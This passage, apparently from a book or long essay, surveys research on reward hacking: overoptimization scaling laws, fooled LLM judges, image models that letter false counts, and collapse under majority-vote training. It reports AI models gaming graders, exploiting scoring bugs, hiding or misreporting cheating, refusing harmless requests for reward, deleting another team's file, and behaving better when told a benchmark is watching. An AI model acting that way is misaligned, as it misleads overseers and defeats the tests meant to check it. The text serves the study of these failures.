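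### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers can check the learned reward for an Atari game against the game's score, but a chatbot has no such score, and asking people to judge its answers at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) solved this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human judges with a model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this *gold model*'s choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Because scoring answers with the gold model took little effort, they could track the true reward, as they had defined it, throughout optimization.

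They plotted the gold score against

d = √KL(π‖π₀)

the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. The square root makes the early part of the curve nearly straight. In the reweighting formula, if c is the price of moving and c is large, the mean proxy score rises by about Var(r)/c, while the KL divergence is about Var(r)/(2c²). The rise is therefore proportional to d. The same holds for the gold score, with a slope that depends on how closely gold and proxy scores agree on the starting policy's answers.

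The gain in gold score, R, followed two simple formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty for moving. Roughly, α describes how much the true reward rises with d early on, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The second formula cannot be exact at the start, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

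Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. The gold score peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. These distances correspond to definite numbers of draws, since the KL divergence of best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n

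provided no two answers tie. The peak is therefore at about 150 draws. With 60,000 draws, d is about 3.2 and the gain has fallen to 0.66, even though the proxy score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve chosen after the fact.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). This is generally much farther from the starting policy than the peak for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain. Some of the changes it makes to the policy evidently affect neither score. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimization, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

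Larger proxy reward models reached higher peaks and lost less afterward. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size, with only β falling as the proxies grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

In this experiment, the larger, more capable policy did not exploit the reward model any faster than the smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. Neither policy did the kind of planning against the reward model that makes a capable cup robot dangerous.

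The main weakness of the design is that the gold model, which stands in for human judgment, is a neural network from the same family as the proxies, so they may share blind spots that people do not have. Exploiting a shared blind spot would raise both scores and look like progress. Real preference data also contains disagreements and careless choices. The general shape of the curve should carry over to real systems, but the peak may be in a different place.

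Later researchers reused the design to test remedies, such as ensembles of reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Performance again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, in some cases before training had gone through the data once. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, because the policy still extrapolates from a limited set of comparisons. The formulas describe the decline but don't explain it. One candidate explanation is Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that a reward model's errors depend on the true reward.

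### Exploits in text

A gold score can show that quality has fallen, but it doesn't show what the policy is writing. The best-known example of text from an over-optimized policy comes from an anecdote that Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told the pseudonymous writer janus. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by janus, reports that OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a language model too long on a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

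A wedding party is a positive subject, so the reward model may have scored it correctly. The researchers wanted cheerful continuations of many different stories, but the reward measured only cheerfulness. As the reweighting formula predicts, strong optimization concentrated nearly all the probability on the type of text with the highest score. This account is secondhand and has no published measurements, so it illustrates the collapse but doesn't show how much training it takes.

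Many developers now use a language model as the judge, either to replace people in the comparisons or to check answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of these judges can be fooled even when they have the correct answer. The judges received a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response was correct. Some accepted responses that contained only a colon, or only an opening such as "Thought process:".

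The researchers discovered the weakness when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings of this kind, which the judge kept accepting. They then trained a new judge with extra examples that labeled such openings as wrong, and it made far fewer of these errors. As with the labeled images of placemats, the extra examples fix a known weakness, but they don't guarantee that the judge will reject phrases nobody has tried.

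### Exploits in images

An image generator can learn to fool the model that scores its images by adding text to them. Black, Janner and colleagues (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on rewards that included judgments from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling that number to the picture. One image had the wrong number of turtles but included garbled lettering that suggested "six turtles". The lettering influenced LLaVA's judgment of what the picture showed.

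The generator did not need to spell correctly. Drawing exactly six turtles is difficult for an image generator, and rough lettering is apparently easier. A person looking at the picture would have noticed the problem at once, so human comparisons would probably have corrected this weakness in the automatic judge.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse case, in which the policy takes images as input and writes text. They trained versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the policy received an image and a question and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the results but was not used in training on this task.

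The failures can be sorted into three categories. In *decision hacking*, the policy exploits a reward that favors one decision, for example by refusing harmless requests because refusals score highly. In *evidence hacking*, it mentions objects that are not in the image to earn reward for citing visual evidence. In *reward-form hacking*, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the image shows. A single answer can belong to more than one category.

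The researchers compared three rewards. The first scored only the structure of the answer and strongly favored refusal. The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for invented details. For the smallest model, the large judge classified these shares of answers as reward hacking:

| Reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
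|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| With reference answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% |

The additional evidence check made the problem slightly worse, because a policy can produce the right keywords without using the image. In a separate task about charts, a vision-language judge that assessed the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking. Adding information to the reward helps only if the component that checks it is hard to exploit.

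Larger models hacked less. With the first reward, the hacking rate in clear cases fell from 42.6 percent for the smallest model to 18.3 percent for the largest. The judge still rated 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers as worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. With the second reward, the largest model's hacking rate was 11.9 percent, and 26.4 percent of its answers got worse, although its average answer improved slightly.

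The learning algorithm also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, the reward function gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 for anything else. Hacking rates were 48 to 53 percent with GRPO and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2 percent for the smallest model to 45.5 percent for the model with 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO is the most resistant to hacking because it scales rewards within each group of answers, which reduces the effect of an extreme reward.

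These results are better evidence about badly designed rewards than about learned ones. In the main task, fixed rules computed the rewards, none of which came from human preferences, and the stress test rewarded the use of a phrase. In those cases the policy largely did what the designers had mistakenly rewarded. Yao and colleagues also conclude that training creates failures, because hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers. That comparison links hacking to reward gains, but it doesn't check whether the earlier answer to the same question was already a failure. The comparison of answers before and after training is better evidence that training did harm.

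### Do newer models cheat less?

Researchers have found much less cheating in some of the newest language models. Most of the tests involve agents that write code or operate computers, where the grader is often a test program instead of a preference model. The tests are relevant here because a capable language model can infer that its work will be graded, which the claw and the Atari agents could not.

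In mid-2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). When METR's researchers asked, the models could identify this as something users would not want. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026) reported that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute had tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

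The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using.

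Comparisons within the benchmark suggest that some developers have learned to train models that cheat less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times the rate of its successor, and Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0 to 19.5 percent, cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty ranges are wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but much too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan also sells evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

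A more worrying explanation for low scores on tests for cheating is that models have become better at recognizing what a grader will reward, which in these tests is honesty. Such a model would score as low as an honest one, and would behave differently only when it predicted that nobody would check or that the checker would reward cheating.

Some evidence for this reading comes from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI examined part of o3's capabilities training, which came before any safety training. It looked for *metagaming*, defined as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. In one example, the model's reasoning covered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround. Such reasoning became more common during training in tests of both behavior and ability, and longer reasoning did not account for the increase. In the tests of behavior,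 explicit remarks that the task might be an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

Models reasoned more about the grader over this period, but successful reward hacking in the training tasks stayed very rare, and misaligned behavior in one test that OpenAI studied closely ended near its starting rate. A model can also think about the grader without acting on those thoughts, or tailor its behavior to the grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The important question is whether the model would act differently if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

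In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whose wishes a model follows when its grader and the company's leadership want different things. Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may suspect a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated the stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They trained two copies of the same model on separate sets of thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set the grader preferred A and the company's leadership preferred B, and in the other the preferences were reversed. If the two copies then behaved differently, the difference showed whose wishes the model followed.

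They applied the method to several stages of the same o3 training run. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its work only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

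The late model's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also used harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 tests. The model's tendency to side with the grader against users or leadership grew during training, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

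To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership. In most tests the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please, although the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. They also tested an open model that another group had trained to reward-hack. Its average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

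These results don't establish how the newest models would behave. The o3 versions had received no safety training, and the rise was weaker or uncertain in some of the programming tests. Later training could remove the model's dependence on the grader or teach it when to hide that dependence. OpenAI's figures are compatible with both. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent between the late stage and the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or merely to stop writing such thoughts down.

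A small test of a current model points toward the second reading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts without the line and 7 percent with it, compared with 57 and 53 percent for the earlier Fable 5.1. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, so the test supports the more hopeful reading too.

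The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one deliberately obvious trap. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Some of the cheating was easy to miss because the model described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. The author at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for false alarms.

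## Why self-supervised rewards are exposed

Human judgments, however flawed, tie a preference model to something outside the agent, and a self-supervised reward lacks that tie. For example, the cup robot's designers might reward it for seeing something new, or for making the camera image resemble a photo of a cup on a tray. These rewards need no labels, so they are inexpensive and can work where people can't judge the outcome. They are also easier to exploit than rewards trained on labels, for four reasons.

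Self-supervised reward models are trained on objectives other than the agent's task. A novelty model learns which images the agent has already seen, and an image compressor learns to reconstruct images. Either model can perform perfectly on its training objective and still reward the wrong behavior. A labeled success classifier may also be wrong about success, but its labels refer to success.

*The agent produces the training data.* Many of these modules keep learning from the agent's rollouts, so every change in the policy changes what they learn. If the cup robot starts leaving cups on the placemat, the module receives more images of cups on placemats. Because these images are unlabeled, the module may come to treat them as normal.

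Self-supervised rewards have no outside labels to show a gap between the reward and the intended behavior. When an exploit spreads, the reward rises, and the module's own training error may fall too, because repetitive behavior is easy to predict. Both changes look like progress until somebody watches the rollouts or compares them with an independent measure.

*The policy and the reward may share one representation.* Designers often compress each image into a short list of numbers and use that list both as the policy's input and to compute the reward. If the list doesn't distinguish the tray from the placemat, the reward is the same for both, and the policy can't tell them apart either. Sharing a camera makes an agent less likely to block it, but when the policy and reward also share a compressed image, any detail the compression drops is missing from both.

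### Distance in a learned image code

A *variational autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and redraws the image from the code. Several methods for teaching robots from goal pictures use such a network to compute the reward. If z_t is the code of the current camera image and z_g the code of the goal picture, the reward is

r_t = −‖z_t − z_g‖²

which is zero when the codes match and falls as they move apart.

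An accurate redrawing has to include everything in the picture, even the robot's own arm. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) showed how this distorts the reward for a simulated arm that has to push a puck to the place shown in the goal picture. Suppose, to simplify, that the code just lists the positions of the arm and puck in centimeters, and that the reward is minus the squared distance between the current code and the goal's code. The puck starts 10 centimeters from its destination, and the goal picture shows the arm 20 centimeters from that destination. If the robot pushes the puck into place and stops there, the arm is 20 centimeters from its goal position and the reward is −400. If it only moves its arm into position, the puck is still 10 centimeters off and the reward is −100. Doing both would earn the maximum of zero, but moving an arm is much easier to learn than pushing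 a puck.

Skew-Fit, an earlier method, uses one code for both the policy and the reward. In two tasks with hurdles on the table, its policy aligned the arm instead of the puck when the goal picture showed them in different places. The code was accurate, since the arm really was out of position, but the designers had in effect rewarded matching the whole picture when they wanted only the puck to match.

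ROLL encodes images separately for the reward and the policy. The robot first moves around an empty table, and a network learns from these recordings to erase the background and the arm from an image. A second autoencoder, trained on pictures of the remaining objects, computes the reward, while the policy still receives a code of the full scene. ROLL clearly beat Skew-Fit on four of five simulated tasks, and the final results were similar on the fifth, opening a door. When the researchers used the full-scene code for the reward as well, the policy learned nothing in one of the hurdle tasks.

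When the arm covers the puck, erasing the arm leaves an image with no puck in it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a network with memory and trained it to give a partly hidden puck the same code as a visible one. With 85 percent of the puck's pixels removed, the average error in its estimated position was about 1 centimeter, compared with 3.1 centimeters without the memory. This method relies on objects moving smoothly and the arm hiding them only briefly. A policy that kept the puck covered would violate the second condition, though the researchers don't report one that did.

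### An arm that took over an object's identity

A tracker can also learn without labels. SCALOR, a network that learns to split a video into objects, gives each object a position, a description of its appearance and an identity that stays the same from frame to frame. In *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020) used SCALOR to train a simulated arm to move small objects around a table. Their first reward measured how close the tracked object was to its goal.

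The agent learned to hold its arm exactly above the object. SCALOR assumes that two objects can't occupy the same position, which is true in space but false in a flat image. SCALOR then assigned the object's identity to the arm, and the agent collected its reward by moving the arm to the object's goal. This is direct evidence that a policy can learn to cause an identity switch, and it shows that the two objects don't need to look alike. The researchers describe the behavior in an appendix and don't report how often it occurred.

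The policy received the same object records that determined the reward. Once the arm had taken on the object's identity in those records, they showed an object moving toward the goal, so neither the policy's input nor the reward indicated a problem.

The researchers replaced the tracked identity with a comparison of appearance. In each frame, the new reward finds the detected object k that looks most like the goal object g and pays

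r = −‖position(k) − position(g)‖

If nothing in the frame looks enough like the object, the agent receives a fixed penalty instead. An arm that doesn't look like the object can no longer be mistaken for it, and a large enough penalty discourages the agent from hiding the object. With a penalty of 1, an agent whose object lies 1.5 units from the goal would still gain by hiding it. The agent with the new reward learned useful skills but did significantly worse than one that received the true positions, perhaps because of hidden objects and faulty detections.

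### Novelty that never runs out

The Pokémon Red agent that earned reward for unfamiliar screens soon left its first room, but then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the game animates the water and flowers and characters walk about. Dharna and colleagues quote the developer's explanation that these elements kept combining into new screens, so the agent could earn reward much more easily there than by travelling to the next town. Just five characters who can each stand on any of six squares produce 7,776 arrangements. After the developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

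Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an imagined agent that never leaves a television showing random images. Its cause is easiest to see in a novelty model that predicts the next image and pays the agent for the prediction error. If x is the actual image and x̂ the prediction, the average reward at a given place is

E‖x − x̂‖² = ‖E[x] − x̂‖² + Var(x)

The first term on the right measures what the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks as the agent collects more data. The second measures the randomness of the scene itself, which no amount of data reduces. As the model learns to predict an ordinary room, the reward there fades and the agent moves on, as intended. A random scene keeps producing reward because the model can never fully predict it, so the agent can get trapped there.

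The screens the Pokémon program was rewarded for really were new, but its designer wanted it to find new places, not just new pictures. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that detected only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape, would avoid this trap but might fall into another at a higher level of description. They also note that flowers and waves were easy to identify as the cause. In a more complex environment, people might see that an agent was stuck without knowing what it was stuck on.

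### Progress learned from the order of video frames

A video of somebody opening a drawer contains free information about progress, because later frames usually show the task closer to completion. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, turned this into a reward. They choose a starting frame i, a goal frame g and a frame j between them, and define progress as

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|

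so frame 30 of a clip that runs from frame 0 to frame 120 has a progress of 0.25. A network learns to predict δ from the three images alone. It outputs an average μ and a measure of uncertainty, and the reward is μ minus a deduction that grows with the uncertainty.

The labels need no human annotation, but they measure time and so assume steady progress. This makes the method a poor fit for repetitive movements such as walking, where the same image recurs throughout the video. The training videos also show only experts. A network that was never trained on images of a gripper missing the handle won't necessarily give them low scores. An older method trained only on expert videos failed all six simulated tasks it was tested on.

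Ayalew and colleagues address this with a method they call push-back. During practice, the network also trains on the agent's own images, and the target for each image is 0.9 times the network's current prediction. The network also keeps training on the expert videos with their original labels. An image that only the agent produces therefore keeps losing value, and after 22 rounds its score would be about a tenth of what it was. Only images that resemble the expert's can give the agent lasting reward.

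Push-back clearly improved results on several tasks, especially opening a door and using a hammer. That doesn't prove agents without it had found an exploit, since their reward may have been uninformative. On the simplest task, reaching a position, push-back seems to have hurt performance. The agent's success peaked after a tenth of the training steps, and its true reward then fell more than it did without push-back. The researchers suspect the method kept penalizing an agent that already behaved much like the expert.

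A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose an image appears in both kinds of data, with expert label y, and the agent supplies a share p of the examples. The prediction settles where

μ = (1 − p) · y + p · 0.9μ

which gives μ = y(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p). If the agent supplies half of the examples, the image keeps 91 percent of its proper score. If it supplies nine tenths, the image keeps only 53 percent. An agent that reaches its goal early and stays there fills its rollouts with images of the goal, so success itself loses the most. A finished task may then score hardly more than a half-finished one that the agent rarely visits.

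The researchers also used the progress network, without push-back, on a real robot, where the policy had no chance to search for the network's errors. They recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, half of them failures, and used the network's scores to weight how closely the robot imitated each movement. The robot did better with these scores than with two rival reward models or with no weighting.

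### Policies trained inside a learned world

A *world model* is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. An agent can practice inside it, which often takes fewer resources than practicing in the real environment, but the agent is then training in an environment that contains all of the model's errors.

Ha and Schmidhuber demonstrated this in 2018 with the video game Doom, in a scenario where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. One network compressed each frame, and another, trained on recordings of random play, predicted what would happen next. They then trained a small policy entirely inside these predictions. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the policy found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving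 in certain ways, which is impossible in the real game.

The gap between scores in the model and in the real game depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's predictions. With almost none, the policy survived about 2,090 steps in the model and about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that acts at random. At this setting, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so much of the gap arose because the model left out the game's main danger. With more randomness, the score fell to about 920 in the model but rose to about 1,090 in the real game. An unpredictable model is harder to exploit because a trick that depends on one exact response often fails.

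The reward rule was correct here, since the researchers wanted the agent to survive. The policy exploited the simulated game to which the rule applied. It shared a representation with the prediction network, receiving that network's internal memory as part of its input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and they suspect that it helped the agent find ways to manipulate the model.

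A flawed world model can also predict states that can't exist, which raises the question of what reward to assign them. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this in a simple game where a spaceship shoots at targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit earns 10 and a bullseye earns 20. The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous screen. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

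A reward function that detects proper explosions is perfectly accurate on every real screen, yet it gives no reward for malformed ones. An agent that plans with this model finds that shooting loses a point and gains nothing. This error isn't exploitation, because it withholds a deserved reward. But a reward function could also give impossible screens too much reward, since accuracy on real data doesn't constrain the error in either direction.

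Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. The reward model then learns to assign each imagined screen z_t the reward that the real game gave for the corresponding screen s_t. It minimizes

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|

where a_t is the action, R the real reward and R̂ the learned one. For a game without randomness, and for action sequences chosen without looking at the screen, Talvitie proved that this sum limits the error in the planner's estimates of future reward. In the version of the game with the narrow patch, planning failed with the "perfect" reward function. With the retrained one, combined with a similar correction to the world model, it worked about as well as planning with a perfect model. The repair depends on real rewards, which a fully self-supervised agent doesn't have.

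### Language models that vote on their own answers

Language models offer the clearest measurements of a self-supervised reward that works and then collapses. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model answers each mathematics problem 32 times. The most common answer serves as the label, and each response y earns

r(y) = 1 if its answer matches the majority, otherwise 0

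The majority vote carries some information about correctness. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority of 31 independent responses is right about 87 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 13 percent of the time, and training pushes the model toward the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer on a given problem to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

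Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on three collections of problems and tested it on other problems. In all three cases, peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. With two of the collections, training with correct answers reached the same peak. With DAPO, the largest collection and a difficult one, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training with correct answers kept improving the model.

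As accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model. The model now answered almost every problem with essentially random text followed by the same final answer. This maximizes the reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. High reward therefore did not show whether the model had greatly improved or collapsed.

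Difficult problems seem to hasten this exploitation, apparently because the model can then make its answers agree much more easily than it can solve the problems. When the researchers trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model improved through three passes over the data and performed about as well as one trained with correct answers on the whole collection. They could identify the easy problems without labels by measuring how often the model's answers agreed. Stopping training when accuracy peaked also worked, and they could detect the peak with correct answers for just 1 percent of the problems.

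Another remedy fixed the labels before training by taking a vote among the original model's answers to each problem. Performance was comparable and training stayed stable. Some of the fixed labels were also wrong, but a model that gave the same answer to every problem would now earn little reward, because that answer would match only a few labels.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) later found majority voting less dependable outside specialized models. Of the several small models they tested, only the one specialized in mathematics improved, and it did so on both mathematics and science problems. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, made temporary gains in science but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding a model for its own confidence, another label-free method, led to collapse in every setting.

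In the same study, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when the researchers replaced up to 70 percent of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one. The wrong labels did not change during training, however, and the remaining labels were correct. The benefit of majority voting also depends on the starting model. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B did not benefit until Rahman and colleagues had trained it on written-out reasoning, and it gained most when they first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

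### Why wrong votes often cancel out

The proposition about single problems doesn't easily explain the early success. If each vote only strengthens the answer a model already prefers, the model shouldn't learn to solve problems it usually gets wrong, yet it sometimes does. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the analysis should cover a whole batch of problems, because they all contribute to one shared update of the model's parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects its own problem, and the important question is whether many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

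Take a batch of B problems in which a share ε of the votes is wrong. Let ρ_g measure how closely the correct contributions point in the same direction, and ρ_e how closely the errors do, with zero meaning that they are unrelated. The errors add a sideways component to the correct update. If each error is about as large as a correct contribution, the relative length R of that component satisfies

R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

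Suppose 30 percent of the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, they average out as the batch grows, and R falls from 0.22 with 256 problems to 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct contributions, they remain however large the batch is, and R falls only from 0.35 to 0.30.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models and found that the errors of majority voting were almost unrelated to one another. At the start of training, the expected update pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Reversing 30 percent of the correct rewards at random left the direction intact, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on response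 length destroyed it. The update from a learned reward model that favored certain kinds of response on every problem also deviated measurably from the correct direction.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a self-generated reward can only amplify existing mistakes. But each comparison covers only the next update from a given point, and over a full run the model trained on correct answers still finished ahead. The result also suggests why collapse can be so abrupt. Giving the same answer to everything is an error shared by every problem, so once that answer begins to win votes, training on the batch reinforces the error instead of canceling it out.

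Small batches may have contributed to the earlier failures. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per update, while in Wilson and colleagues' main model the shared correct direction began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 problems. The comparison is only suggestive, because that threshold varies between models and successive updates also average out some errors.

### When the agent's own data repair the reward

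An exploit produces its own evidence, which is the best argument for letting a module learn from the agent. Adversarial methods use that evidence by training a classifier to tell expert images from the agent's. If a kind of image makes up a share e of the expert data and a of the agent's, and the classifier sees equal amounts of both, its best possible output is

e / (e + a)

Expert recordings never show the cup on the placemat, so e is zero, and the score for that scene falls to zero once the classifier has learned from the agent's visits. This correction doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. Early success classifiers that treated a robot's own images as failures benefited from the same effect.

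The repair depends on where the module's training targets come from. A world model that has never seen an agent dodge fireballs can learn from new recordings of the real game, because the game supplies the correct next frame. Talvitie's reward model likewise learns from real scores. In both cases, visiting a misjudged state more often provides more correct data about it. In majority voting, the policy supplies the targets, so changing the policy also changes the targets. After a complete collapse, every response to a problem earns the same reward. Because no response scores above average, training stops changing the policy, and the error is permanent unless something outside the vote intervenes.

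Adversarial training lies between these cases. The expert data stay fixed and anchor the scores, but the method treats the agent's images as inferior even when they show success. It therefore corrects errors best early in training, when the agent mostly fails, and becomes less reliable as the agent improves. Methods that learn from successes and unlabeled images try to avoid this problem by not assuming that every rollout is a failure. An adversarial classifier can also give a poor reward at any stage of training. In simulated tests by Ayalew and colleagues, GAIL, a well-known adversarial method, did worse than their own method on most tasks.

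More data from the agent doesn't help if the representation has discarded the relevant difference. Suppose an image encoding represents a cup on the tray and a cup on the placemat by the same numbers. If a fifth of the expert images show the tray and a fifth of the agent's show the placemat, the classifier gives both scenes a score of one half. It can't lower one score without lowering the other. The designers would have to change the encoding, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave the reward its own view of the objects.

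## Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and limits on optimization

A reward model returns a score even for an image unlike anything in its training data, and the score doesn't show that it is a guess. Designers can look for such guesses by training several models, called an *ensemble*, and comparing their outputs. Other safeguards leave the reward model's errors in place but limit how far the agent can exploit them during training.

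### Why separately trained models disagree

Suppose the cup robot's designers train three success classifiers on the same labeled images, in which the tray is always gray and rectangular. Many parameter settings fit those labels equally well. Each network starts from random parameters and is trained on the images in a random order, so one may rely on the tray's color and another on its shape. They agree on the training images but may disagree about a round gray placemat, because the training images never show color and shape separately. Disagreement is therefore a rough sign that the training data include too few images like the one being classified. Agreement doesn't rule out error, since all three classifiers can mistake a gray rectangular placemat for the tray.

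An ensemble needs a rule that turns its members' scores into one reward. The usual choices are the mean, the minimum, and a penalized mean,

mean − λ · (standard deviation of the members' scores)

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. In this example, λ is 1:

| Outcome | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
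| Exploit of two members | 0.99, 0.98, 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Error shared by all | 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The mean ranks the exploit above the honest success. The minimum reverses that order, and so does the penalized mean for any λ above about 0.11. But every rule ranks the shared error first. Raising λ only increases its lead, because the members' scores for it vary even less than their scores for the honest success.

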